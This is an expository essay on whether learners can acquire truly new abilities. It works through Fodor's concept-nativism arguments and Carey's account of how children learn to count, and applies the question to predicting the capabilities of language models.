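# Whether a learner can acquire truly new abilities, and what the answer implies for the limits and safety of AI

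## What "a new ability" can mean

Philosophers of mind, cognitive scientists and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked whether a learner can acquire a truly new ability. Children who learn to count and adults who learn to drive can then do things they could not do before. But every learner starts with senses, a memory, some basic ideas and some ways of combining them. Perhaps all later learning only selects from these or rearranges them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a strong version of this view and concluded that nobody can learn a concept that they could not already express.

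*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) finds a version of the puzzle in Alan Turing's 1950 writing about machines that learn. Turing raised, then dismissed, the difficulty that a machine's rules of operation fix how it will react to anything that could happen to it, so it is hard to see how learning could change them.

The question matters in practice for AI because developers and governments want to know what a system will be able to do before anyone relies on it, and often they cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before release do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. If learners only rearrange what they already have, a list of a system's parts might show in advance everything it could ever do. Some researchers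 have made a claim of this kind about language models, the AI systems that produce text, and concluded that the models are safe because they gain no new skills.

### Skills, concepts and their parts

A skill, or ability, is reliable success on a defined class of tasks under stated conditions. The success must be reliable because almost any system succeeds now and then. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each next piece of text at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of giving any correct answer that a real language model gives, but it is able to do almost nothing. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

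Whether a learner shows an ability also depends on the conditions. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may fail in a badly lit room without having lost the ability, and a language model may fail a task under one wording of the request and pass it under another. Harding and Sharadin use an old distinction from linguistics between competence (having the ability) and performance (showing it on a given occasion). A learner can also give a correct answer without having the ability. A model instructed to answer "57" to every question will get 23 + 34 right without doing any addition.

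*Skill Neologisms* (2026) uses "skill" to mean a reusable procedure, such as arithmetic, as opposed to knowledge of facts. This fits the definition above. Software developers now also use the word for a package of written instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load when it needs them, as in *SkVM* (2026). Such a package is a document rather than an ability, though it may help a model succeed at something.

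A concept is a mental representation that can be part of many different thoughts. Someone who has the concept DOG can think that a dog is barking, that dogs are not cats, or that there is no dog in the house. Fodor's argument is about concepts, while experiments on language models measure skills, and having a concept is not the same as having a skill. But the puzzle has the same structure for both, because concepts and skills can both have parts.

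A primitive is a concept or operation that has no parts of the same kind within a given system. A composition combines primitives or earlier compositions into a new whole. Rule and Piantadosi give an example from a computer model of how children learn the meanings of words. The model starts with primitives such as CAUSE, GO and UP and can combine them into LIFT, since to lift something is to cause it to go up. Whether something is primitive depends on the system, so LIFT could be a primitive in another model.

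Operations on strings of digits can illustrate the remaining terms. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small language models on two such operations. F rotates a five-digit string left by one place, so 12345 becomes 23451. G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry, so 12345 becomes 42345 and 90210 becomes 20210. The order matters, because applying F and then G to 12345 gives 53451, while applying G and then F gives 23454.

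The closure of a set of primitives is everything that one can build from them by the allowed ways of combining. Suppose that the only way of combining is to do one operation after another, as many times as one likes. The closure of F alone then contains just five operations, since five rotations put the string back as it was. Including G raises the total to 500,000. Seven Gs in a row add 21 to the first digit, which has the same effect as adding 1, and rotations bring each digit to the front in turn. So some sequence of Fs and Gs will add any chosen amounts to the five digits, which makes 100,000 possibilities, and leave the string in any of its five rotations. But no sequence of Fs and Gs reverses every string, because neither operation changes the circular order of the five places.

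Expressive power is the range of things a system can represent or compute, whether or not it ever does. Rule and Piantadosi compare it to the programming language Python. Programmers write new Python programs every day, but none of these programs enables Python to express something it could not express before. A system can therefore keep producing new things without any change in its expressive power.

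### Three senses of "new"

Suppose a learner must turn 12345 into 53451 by applying F and then G, and does so reliably only after training. What the training added depends on what the learner could do beforehand.

It may be that the learner could already do F and then G, but rarely, say in 2 attempts out of 100. Training that raises this to 98 out of 100 is **amplification**. Researchers look for it with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

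pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is 0.02, pass@1 is 2% and pass@64 is 73%. After training, pass@1 is 98% and pass@64 is practically 100%. Training therefore helps a user who asks once much more than one who can ask 64 times and pick out the right answer. Qu treats this pattern as the typical sign of amplification.

A different learner correctly rotates a string (F) or adds three to its first digit (G) whenever asked, but has never done one after the other. If training leads it to do F and then G, the change is **composition**. The combination is new to this learner, but it was already in the closure of its primitives.

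The third possibility is that the learner can do F but not G. Starting from 12345, it can reach 23451, 34512, 45123 and 51234 before returning to 12345, but it can't reach 53451. It could still guess the answer, as UNIFORM could, but a random five-digit string has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. Training that teaches the learner G is **acquisition of a primitive**, and it enlarges the closure of the learner's primitives.

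To tell these cases apart in a real model, Qu measures two things before training starts. Support is how often the model already produces complete correct solutions within a feasible number of samples. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each component step when asked for that step alone. Qu scores coverage by the least reliable step, since one weak step can spoil the whole solution. High support with high coverage points to amplification, low support with high coverage to a need for composition, and low support with low coverage to a missing primitive. High support with low coverage would be odd, because the model would be completing the task without being able to do its steps reliably. In that case, Qu advises suspecting the measurement first, since the model may be solving the task by another route or may have memorised the answers.

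None of these boundaries is sharp. No finite number of samples can distinguish a solution that never occurs from one that occurs extremely rarely, so researchers have to choose a threshold, and their choices differ. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the model answers it correctly more than about once in 100 to once in 1,000 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. It treats a success rate below about 2.3% as inability, because that is roughly the highest rate still compatible with seeing no success in 128 attempts, and counts as capability only a rate of at least 12.5%, or one success in eight. The learner that succeeds in 2 attempts out of 100 has the capability by the looser standard but not by the stricter one, so whether training it to 98% amplifies an old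 capability or creates a new one depends on the standard.

Whether an ability counts as new also depends on whether we look at single steps or the whole task. Wang and colleagues consider a task of five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole task with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, and 128 attempts will more likely than not all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the rate for the whole task rises to 0.7^5, or about 17%. Training has only amplified what the model could already do at each step, but the model now sometimes completes a task it almost always failed before.

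An average score can hide the difference between failing at a task and doing it unreliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two models that attempt ten tasks four times each. The first solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. The second solves nine tasks at least once, but none every time. Both could average 60%, but only the first is plainly unable to do four of the tasks.

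In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. The first kind of newness is the relevant one for what learners can acquire, because a child who works out long division alone has gained an ability even if many people already had it. Boden also distinguishes between combining familiar ideas, exploring a style of thinking, and transforming that style so that previously impossible thoughts become possible.

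*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts Boden's scheme to test language models on mathematics. In its "exploratory" problems, a model trained to count rectangles in an octagon must count them in a twelve-sided figure. In its "compositional" problems, the model must combine two methods it learned separately, such as finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. Its "transformative" problems require a change of approach, for instance from listing every case to counting too many and subtracting the excess. Solving these need not involve acquiring a primitive, because a model that can already count and subtract has the parts of the new approach and lacks only the idea of combining them in that way. In terms of F and G, this is closer to composition, though the composition is hard to find.

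### How developers make and change a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers and connected to each other. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does with a given text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the weights are random before training. The architecture, which the developers choose, determines the network's expressive power in the strict sense, meaning the functions it could compute under some setting of its weights. Training changes the weights from one setting to another.

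The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers feed the network an immense quantity of text and have it predict each next piece from what came before. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the prediction errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

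Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model on pairs of requests and good responses so that it learns to imitate the responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the step that commonly follows. Qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to define with a single correct response, so people compare several of the model's outputs instead. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model to score outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs that score higher. Training on these scores is reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards for one's own attempts.

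Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the developers don't need human comparisons. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at each problem, a program judges them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is simple to set up for F and G. The model writes out its steps from 12345, and Qu's checking program gives a reward only if every intermediate string and the final answer are correct.

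One base model can be trained into several different models. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a family of models with openly published training data and code. The family includes a "Think" version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, an "Instruct" version that answers directly, and an "RL-Zero" version made by applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The RL-Zero version was made so that researchers could study how the pretraining data affects what reinforcement learning does.

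Pretraining, instruction tuning and both kinds of reinforcement learning change the model's weights, but prompting does not. A prompt is the text a user gives the finished model, and it may contain instructions, definitions or worked examples. For instance, a user could write that 12345 becomes 42345 and 90210 becomes 20210, then ask what 61111 becomes. If the model answers 91111, it has done the task by in-context learning, which means it used the examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. A new conversation without the examples starts from those same weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported this behaviour in GPT-3, typically with 10 to 100 examples, and stressed that it involved "no gradient updates or fine-tuning". *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes it as learning while the model is in use, without any update to its parameters.

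Harding and Sharadin treat a language model as the function defined by its weights and architecture, and the prompt as one of the conditions under which the model is tested. By this definition, each stage of training produces a different model, while changing the prompt only changes the conditions for the same model.

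## Fodor's argument that nothing new can be learned

Fodor developed his argument for human minds. He published three main versions, in 1975, 1981 and 2008, and reached a different conclusion each time. In all three, he distinguishes learning a concept from merely acquiring it. A blow to the head, a pill or brain surgery might give someone a new concept, but that would not count as learning. Fodor holds that when someone learns a concept, their experiences give them evidence about what it applies to.

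He thought that only one process, forming and testing hypotheses, fits this description. *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) illustrates it with the kind of experiment he had in mind. A psychologist invents a word such as "flurg", asks a volunteer which cards are flurg, and says after each card whether the answer was right. The volunteer may first guess that flurg means circular, then find out that a red circle is not flurg, and eventually settle on green. But the volunteer needed the concept GREEN to form that last hypothesis, so it is hard to see how they could have learned GREEN from the experiment.

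### 1975: nobody can learn a more powerful language

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor proposed that people think in a system of mental symbols that combine much as words do. His argument about learning, as Rule and Piantadosi reconstruct it, goes roughly like this:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and confirming one of them.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis only by using concepts that the learner already has.
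3. If those concepts combine to express the new concept, then learning it adds nothing to what the learner can express.
4. If they do not, then the new concept is a primitive for this learner, who cannot form the right hypothesis.
5. So nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than the one they already have.

The operations F and G from the previous section illustrate step 4. Suppose a learner can only hypothesize that F, the rotation, was applied some number of times. The learner then sees G turn 12345 into 42345. All five of its possible hypotheses are wrong, and more examples of G will not give it a sixth.

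Learners of this kind can still change their minds a great deal. *Learning as conditional inference* gives the example of a learner who thinks that a coin is either fair or a trick coin that lands heads 95% of the time, and who at first gives the trick coin a probability of 1 in 1,000. Heads is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 times as likely with the trick coin as with the fair one, so by Bayes' theorem every head multiplies the odds of a trick coin by 1.9. The probability of a trick coin rises to about 2% after five heads in a row, 38% after ten, and 94% after fifteen.

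Now suppose the coin actually alternates between heads and tails. Tails is a tenth as likely with the trick coin as with the fair one, so each heads-tails pair multiplies the odds that the coin is the trick one by 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The learner becomes more and more certain that the coin is fair. It will never conclude that the coin alternates, because that hypothesis was not on the list.

Fodor calls this process belief fixation. The data change how strongly the learner believes each hypothesis but add no new hypotheses. Goodman et al. (2008), who build such models, acknowledge that the standard Bayesian framework shows how to learn from a given set of hypotheses, "but not where this hypothesis space comes from". Rule and Piantadosi point out that the same argument applies to a neural network, since the set of its possible weights is fixed before training.

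### 1981: nearly all single-word concepts are innate

The 1975 argument leaves open how many concepts are primitive. If people could build CARBURETOR out of a few simple ideas, they would need only those ideas to start with. In 1981 Fodor argued that they cannot. Laurence and Margolis set out the argument in steps, which I have shortened here to their core:

1. Leaving aside miracles and futuristic science, every concept is either learned or innate.
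2. People can learn a concept only by testing hypotheses.
3. They can learn in this way only concepts that are composed of other concepts.
4. Nearly all single-word concepts are not composed of other concepts.
5. So nearly all single-word concepts are innate.

The argument depends most on step 4, which Fodor defended by showing how definitions fail. One of his examples is the verb "paint". If it means "cover with paint", then a paint factory that explodes and covers the spectators has painted them, which is wrong. Adding that a person must do the covering isn't enough, because someone who kicks over a bucket and covers their own shoes hasn't painted the shoes. Adding that the person must do it on purpose isn't enough either, because Michelangelo covered the Sistine Chapel's ceiling with paint on purpose, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. And if covering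 the surface has to be the painter's main intention, then Michelangelo painted the tip of his brush every time he dipped it. Laurence and Margolis suspect that the last case merely sounds odd and doesn't refute the definition, but they offer no definition that works.

Many psychologists had already rejected the idea that concepts are definitions and thought of them instead as prototypes, or summaries of typical examples. Fodor replied that prototypes do not combine the way concepts do. A typical pet is a dog or a cat and a typical fish is something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish.

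If single-word concepts are innate, experience must still play some role, since babies do not think about carburetors. Fodor proposed that the right experience triggers an innate concept, making it available without giving any evidence for it, much as pressing a switch turns on a light. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, estimates that this would require over 500,000 innate concepts for the simple words in the Oxford English Dictionary alone. (Carey, a psychologist, has her own theory of how children build new primitives when they learn to count.) Fodor ended the 1981 paper by admitting "I am not convinced myself".

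The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought Fodor's conclusion was plainly false. He argued that evolution could not have given people an innate concept of a carburetor, because that would have required anticipating future cultures. Laurence and Margolis agree that Darwin's theory is more credible than Fodor's argument if the two conflict, but they find the objection unhelpful because it does not identify a false premise. Fodor could also answer that brains may have capacities that evolution never selected for. The objection also does not apply to the 2008 version of his argument, in which he no longer concludes that concepts are innate.

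### 2008: nobody can learn any concept

In 1981 Fodor still allowed that people might learn complex concepts, such as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, by putting simpler ones together. In *LOT 2* (2008) he withdrew this. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, quote his verdict that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused". The new argument does not depend on which concepts have parts:

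1. Learning a concept means testing hypotheses about what it applies to.
2. To learn GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, a learner must test the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or triangular.
3. To test that hypothesis, the learner must think of things as green or triangular.
4. Anyone who can think of things in this way already has the concept.
5. So nobody can learn GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, and the same goes for every other concept.

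Fodor had tried out this version at a 2005 symposium, transcribed in Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*. There he criticized psychologists for treating a concept as a skill, usually the skill of sorting things into those that fall under it and those that don't. He thought that sorting depends on already having the concept, because people can think about things they cannot sort, he said, but cannot sort things they cannot think about. If he is right, a limit on someone's concepts also limits some of their skills.

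### Fodor's way out and what it costs

Fodor wanted experience to play some role in how people acquire concepts, so in 2008 he proposed that they do so in two stages. Someone who meets several dogs first learns a stereotype, a statistical summary of what dogs tend to be like. The brain then "locks" onto the property of being a dog, and the person has the concept DOG. On this account, the concept, unlike the stereotype, is not learned, because locking is a brute neural process in which evidence and reasoning play no part. Fodor suggested that concepts might be like attractors, so that a stereotype that comes close enough to one falls into it, as a marble rolls into a hollow.

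Margolis and Laurence argue that this proposal undermines Fodor's argument. If all learning is hypothesis testing, then to learn a stereotype, a learner must form a hypothesis about it, and so must already have the stereotype. If people can learn stereotypes some other way, then perhaps they can learn concepts that way too.

The proposal also does not easily explain why people acquire the concepts they do. Many people have nearly the same stereotype for gerbils and hamsters, yet they can acquire one concept without the other. Speakers of different languages agree fairly well on the best examples of basic colours but draw the boundaries in different places, and children pick up the boundaries used in their own language. A student can acquire the concept of a valid argument from a teacher's definition, before having any stereotype of one. In each case, the concept people acquire depends on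 what they are told or what interests them, and a process that bypasses psychology should not be sensitive to that.

If locking can supply concepts that were not there before, experience can leave a person able to think things they previously could not. This is Fodor's largest concession on whether learners can gain anything new, since he denies only that the person *learned* to think these things. He does suggest that the layout of the attractors is innate at first, which would limit the concepts within reach, but he leaves open that learning may change the layout.

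### Does all learning test hypotheses?

All three versions assume that learning a concept means testing hypotheses. The philosophers Jerry Samet and Owen Flanagan pointed out that plenty of learning involves no hypothesis testing, as when a person learns to avoid a food after being sick once or learns to swing a golf club. Samet added that people can acquire things that are neither learned nor innate, such as colds. Fodor could reply that an aversion, a golf swing and a cold are not concepts. Laurence and Margolis similarly object that none of these examples shows how anyone could acquire a concept.

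Margolis and Laurence later gave examples that do involve concepts. Someone who has the concepts BLACK and SWAN will immediately form the concept BLACK SWAN when they first see one. A logic student can form the concept VALID ARGUMENT by understanding a teacher's explanation. A mind might also track which features occur together and automatically form a concept for any pair that usually does. Fodor would have to say either that nothing was learned in these cases or that the learners were secretly testing hypotheses. It is implausible that nothing was learned, because the new concepts depend in a sensible way on what the person saw or heard, unlike the effects of a blow to the head. Hypothesis testing is an extra step for which there is no evidence, and a student who understands the teacher already has what they need to form the concept.

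At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler argued that newborns cannot be testing hypotheses because they have no concepts in which to state them. She proposed that babies have a mechanism that redescribes what they see in simpler terms, using about 16 innate spatial primitives such as CONTACT and UP. A baby's first concept of an animal might be of something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. Her proposal rejects Fodor's account of learning but does not refute his 1975 conclusion, because the baby's concept ANIMAL can still be built from the primitives, as can BLACK SWAN and VALID ARGUMENT if the learner already has their parts.

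Dedre Gentner, another psychologist at the symposium, described an experiment in which four-year-olds chose which of two pictures was more like a third. They were right nearly 70% of the time when the matching pictures both showed, for example, a steady increase in size. When they had to match an increase in size with an increase in shading, they did no better than chance. Another group did eight of the easier problems first and then did much better on the harder ones, although nobody had told them which answers were right. Gentner thinks comparing the easier pictures brought out a pattern the children did not have to guess in advance. But the experiment can't show whether they gained a concept of steady increase or began to use one they already had.

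### Must a learner already have the concept?

Even if learning does involve testing hypotheses, Fodor's 2008 argument may fail, because a learner might finish the testing before forming the concept. Margolis and Laurence imagine a dancer who watches her classmates to learn a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She corrects her idea of the dance several times until she has missed only one move. Then she spots that move and is sure she knows the whole sequence. She puts all eight moves together in one thought only after that. If she is less sure, she may form the full concept and then watch again to check it. In that case her learning takes a while and includes both forming the concept and confirming it, so she still need not have had the concept before she began.

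*Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism* (Cain, 2013) defends Fodor by arguing that the dancer had the concept all along, because she had its parts and knew how to combine them. On this view, thinking of an angry aardvark for the first time does not enlarge someone's stock of concepts, just as understanding a new sentence about hedgehogs does not enlarge their language. People already have every concept that can be built from their primitive ones. Using "have" in this way makes the 2008 conclusion much less surprising. It also does not carry over to skills, since a learner who can do F and G separately may still fail whenever it has to do one after the other.

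In *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, Deigan (2021) finds another gap. Fodor assumes that anyone who thinks a thought was able to think it. But people sometimes do things by luck that they are not able to do. Someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 may draw number 58 without having the ability to draw that number. The same distinction between luck and ability separates a capable language model from UNIFORM, the program that answers at random.

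Deigan applies this to a computer model of how children learn about magnets. The model makes random changes to its current theory and tends to keep those that fit the observations better. Suppose a child divides objects into magnets, which attract each other, and everything else. The child then notices that some objects stick to magnets but not to each other. A random change adds a third category, magnetic objects, and the child keeps the new theory because it fits better. The child could not reliably have thought of this category beforehand but can afterwards, and gained that ability by testing a hypothesis.

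Fodor could answer that the rules for generating theories must have allowed for the new category from the start. Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum, who designed the model, concede that his scepticism is justified in this sense. Deigan replies that a learner able to generate any of a vast number of theories need not already represent each one, just as English speakers do not already represent every English sentence. I think Fodor and Deigan are right about different questions. Deigan shows how a learner could acquire a concept, if having it means being able to use it reliably. But he does not show that a learner can go beyond the theories its rules can generate, which is what Fodor denied in 1975.

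### Can experience produce a new primitive?

To refute the 1975 argument, a critic has to show how someone could learn a concept that their existing concepts cannot express. Laurence and Margolis try to do this using Fodor's own theory of meaning. According to that theory, a mental symbol means *dog* because dogs reliably activate it. A cat on a dark night may activate it too, but only because dogs do. To have the concept, a person needs only something in their mind that keeps the symbol connected to dogs, not a definition of a dog or any particular belief about dogs.

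Laurence and Margolis describe how a child could set up such a connection. When the child sees an unfamiliar animal, such as a dog, the child creates a new symbol and begins to store information about the animal with it, mainly its shape, but also its movements, markings and sounds. The child also assumes that animals of one kind share some hidden nature, and so stops applying the symbol to a toy dog after learning that it is a toy. Together, the stored information and this assumption make the symbol track dogs. The symbol is still primitive, because the information does not define it. Another child could store different information and end up with the same concept.

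There is evidence that children have both tendencies. In one experiment, three-year-olds learned that an oddly shaped object was "a dax". They judged 95% of objects with the same shape to be daxes too, but only 60% of objects with a different shape. In another, four- and five-year-olds more often said that a dog would stop being a dog, or stop doing what dogs do, if someone removed its insides than if someone removed its fur. These experiments support the ingredients of the account but do not show that children combine them to make new primitives. Laurence and Margolis call their account a sketch.

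Fodor answered Laurence in person at the 2005 symposium. For Fodor, experience has to provide evidence for what someone learns. He imagined people built so that studying hydrodynamics made the concept DOG pop into their heads. They would have learned hydrodynamics, but acquired DOG without learning it. Similarly, many ancient Greeks thought that stars were holes in the curtain of heaven, and this false theory still connected their concept to stars. Margolis and Laurence reply that these cases are flukes, unlike that of a child who looks at dogs, stores accurate information about them and ends up with a concept of dogs. They add that Fodor needed to show that learning is impossible in every case, and a few cases where it doesn't happen can't show that.

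Cain accepts that a child could learn a primitive concept in this way but doubts that children often do. Milk is mostly water, but it is milk because an animal produces it to feed its young, whereas water is water because of its chemistry. To learn both concepts, a child must assume the right kind of hidden nature for each, and adults rarely explain which kind applies. This is a good objection to the account as a description of how children learn, but in making it Cain gives up Fodor's claim that such learning is impossible.

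In *The origins of concepts*, Weiskopf (2008) argues that several mechanisms can create new primitives. In one of them, as Rule and Piantadosi describe it, a person turns a description into a name. Someone who lacks the concept SANDWICH may think of a sandwich as "the thing I had for lunch". If they coin a new symbol for that kind of thing, they can still think about sandwiches tomorrow, when they have pizza for lunch and the description picks out something else. Fodor would probably ask what makes the symbol stand for sandwiches rather than snacks or food in general. If the person has sandwiches in mind as such, they already have the concept, and if not, the connection looks like another case of locking. Weiskopf answers that these mechanisms count as learning because people have good reasons to use them.

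### The weakest premise

The weakest premise is that all concept learning is hypothesis testing. As a claim about how people learn, it has clear counterexamples, such as the logic student who learns a concept by understanding its definition. Fodor can protect the premise by refusing to call anything else learning, but then his conclusion no longer limits what people can gain from experience. Laurence saw this at the symposium and offered to give up the word "learning". The child's new concept would then be neither learned nor innate, but the child would still have gained it by paying attention to dogs.

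Fodor's other premises are harder to dismiss. Few single-word concepts have good definitions, and a learner who can only choose among hypotheses cannot choose one that is not among them. Rule and Piantadosi question whether people can gain any expressive power, since a human mind may already be able to express every possible computation. But without the premise about hypothesis testing, Fodor has not proved that people cannot acquire new primitives, and whether they ever do must be settled by evidence about particular concepts.

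## Learning to count: the test case for bootstrapping

Carey's main example of a newly learned primitive is number. She argues that two-year-olds cannot represent exactly seven things but learn to by about three and a half. She calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The learner first memorises a set of symbols that mean almost nothing, then gives them meaning by analogy with something the learner already understands. If Carey is right, children learn concepts that their earlier concepts could not express, which Fodor argued in 1975 is impossible.

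### What the child starts with

In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey credits infants with two systems that deal with number. One is an approximate sense of quantity, which rats, pigeons and monkeys also have. It compares groups by their ratio, so telling 10 from 20 is easy and telling 10 from 11 is impossible. The other system keeps track of individual objects. When an infant sees crackers go into two buckets, it stores one mental symbol for each cracker and uses these symbols to decide which bucket to crawl to. The infant can store only about three symbols at a time, and it represents three crackers as "cracker, cracker, cracker", with no symbol for the number three.

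Language adds another resource before age two, when children begin to understand words such as "a", "some" and "all". "A cracker" means nearly the same as "one cracker", but no word of this kind means exactly seven. Carey concludes that none of these resources can represent seven, let alone 342,689,455.

### From reciting to counting

Shortly after their second birthday, American middle-class children can recite the first number words while pointing to one object after another. They take another year and a half or more to work out how counting this way gives the number of objects.

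Psychologists discovered the delay with the Give-N task, in which an experimenter asks a child for a specific number of objects. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) summarizes the findings. Children first become one-knowers, who give one object when asked for one but do not know the exact meaning of any other number word. Some seven to nine months later they become two-knowers, who give one or two objects correctly but grab a handful when asked for three or more, even if they can recite the words up to six or higher. They then learn "three" and sometimes "four". At around three and a half, they stop learning the words one at a time and can suddenly give any number within their counting range. Psychologists call a child at this stage a cardinal-principle knower, or full counter.

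The pattern does not seem to come from difficulty handing over toys. Children who have not yet become full counters also cannot estimate the size of groups larger than the number words they know, or say how many there will be if someone adds one object to such a group. Carey reports that a child who is a one-knower on one task is a one-knower on all the others. These children do distinguish the later number words from nonsense words. When the psychologist Karen Wynn asked children who did not know the exact meaning of "four" to show her four balloons, they pointed to the picture with several balloons rather than the one with few. They showed no such preference when she asked for "blicket balloons".

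### Next word, one more object

In Carey's explanation of the sudden change, the child memorises the list "one, two, three, four" much as they would memorise "a, b, c, d". The words have a fixed order, and the child says one for each object, but the words have no further meaning. Separately, the child learns what the first few words mean by using the system that tracks objects. For "two", the child keeps a model of two individuals in long-term memory and applies the word to any group that matches the model one to one. This works up to three or four, where the tracking system reaches its limit.

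The child then uses the word "three" both to name groups that match a stored model and as the last word when counting such a group. Carey thinks this coincidence prompts the child to match the order of the number words to the order of group sizes. Each step from "one" to "two" to "three" goes with adding one object, so the child guesses that the same is true further along the list. If "six" is the word for some group, then "seven" is the word for that group with one more object.

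Carey calls the resulting concept of exactly seven a primitive because the child does not define it in terms of earlier concepts. Its meaning comes partly from its place in the list and from the counting procedure. Memorising the list, like memorising a telephone number, involves no hypothesis testing.

A rival account, by the psychologists Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel, holds that children are born with a wordless counting system that can get from any number to the next. They need only discover that the spoken words match it. But then it is puzzling that the discovery takes so long. Carey also points to people who have no list of number words, such as the Pirahã of the Amazon and deaf people who grew up without a sign language and invented their own gestures. Studies of these groups found no sign of a further number system. Some of the evidence is less clear, though, because people without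 number words can still match large groups of objects exactly, one to one.

### Do full counters know that numbers never end?

Every whole number has a successor, the number that is one greater. A child could pass Give-N up to ten without knowing this about numbers in general. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey replies to her critics and cites experiments from 2008 and 2009 in which only full counters understood, even implicitly, that adding one object means moving to the next number word. Some children at earlier stages did know that later words stand for larger groups. These results show that the idea does not come before full counting, but not that every full counter has it or applies it to every number.

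Carey herself doubts that a three-year-old has any mental symbol for "successor". In her account, full counters take about six months to connect the list of number words with their approximate sense of quantity, and only then conclude that there is no highest number. Rule and Piantadosi, citing research up to 2022, say that children need many years to master the concept of natural number.

One child, known as D.S., knew of numbers above a million but had not drawn that conclusion. D.S. told an experimenter that the numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then start again from zero. When the experimenter suggested that a million one hundred came next, D.S. answered, "I wish there was a million and one hundred", but insisted that there wasn't.

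### Jan and Fran

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, had already built an objection to Carey around a similar case. They imagine three-year-old twins, Jan and Fran, who can recite the words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both twins make Carey's inference that the next word means one more object. Fran then learns the rest of the English number words, but a diabolical parent teaches Jan to go from "nine" to "none" and start again. Some months later, the twins say how many cookies are on a plate:

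| Cookies | Fran | Jan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | three | three |
| 9 | nine | nine |
| 10 | ten | none |
| 11 | eleven | one |
| 21 | twenty-one | one |

Jan follows the rule as strictly as Fran does, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But Jan's system has only ten numbers, and each comes after another, whereas the natural numbers have a beginning and no end. So the inference cannot be what gives Fran the concept of natural number.

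Rips and colleagues think this problem is worse than the one every theory of learning faces, which is that any finite set of observations fits many different rules. When the twins make their inference, neither knows any word after "nine", so "the next word" does not yet mean anything beyond that point, and they are not choosing between two ways of continuing.

Three extra conditions would fix the problem. The list must have a first word that follows no other, no two words can have the same next word, and every word must be reachable from the first. But these are the axioms the mathematician Richard Dedekind used to define the natural numbers. Rips and colleagues point out that a child who knew them would not need the bootstrap.

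In 2014 Carey agreed that a child who has just become a full counter does not yet have a general concept of the integers. She claims only that the child has new concepts for the particular numbers on their list, and that richer concepts come from later episodes of bootstrapping. The objection is much weaker against this smaller claim. Before the parent interferes, Jan and Fran can both count out exactly seven cookies, which neither could do when they knew only "one", "two" and "three". The smaller claim would be enough for Carey's dispute with Fodor, since a single new concept of this kind would refute his 1975 argument.

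### Rey: were the concepts there all along?

The philosopher Georges Rey doubts even the smaller claim. In *Innate and Learned* (2014), he distinguishes two kinds of expressive power. Functional expressive power is what a child can actually use in thinking, while semantic expressive power is what the child's primitives and logic could express in principle. A learner who can do F and G separately, but has never done one after the other, gains functional power by learning the sequence, but no semantic power.

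Rey accepts that bootstrapping can increase functional power. But he argues that it presupposes the semantic power Carey wants it to explain, because a child has to understand an analogy to use it. The few groups a child has counted also fit endless other rules, including one in which "five" is the last word before the count starts again. To settle on "one more" rather than any of these, Rey thinks, the child must already be able to express it. In his terms, children *possess* number concepts from the start, and learning makes the concepts *manifest*, or available for thought.

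Carey replies that possession in this sense is empty. If possessing a concept only means that one could end up using it, then babies possess QUARK and DEMOCRACY, which even Fodor's strongest opponents would accept. She also objects to the idea that possessed concepts are a store of hypotheses from which the child selects.

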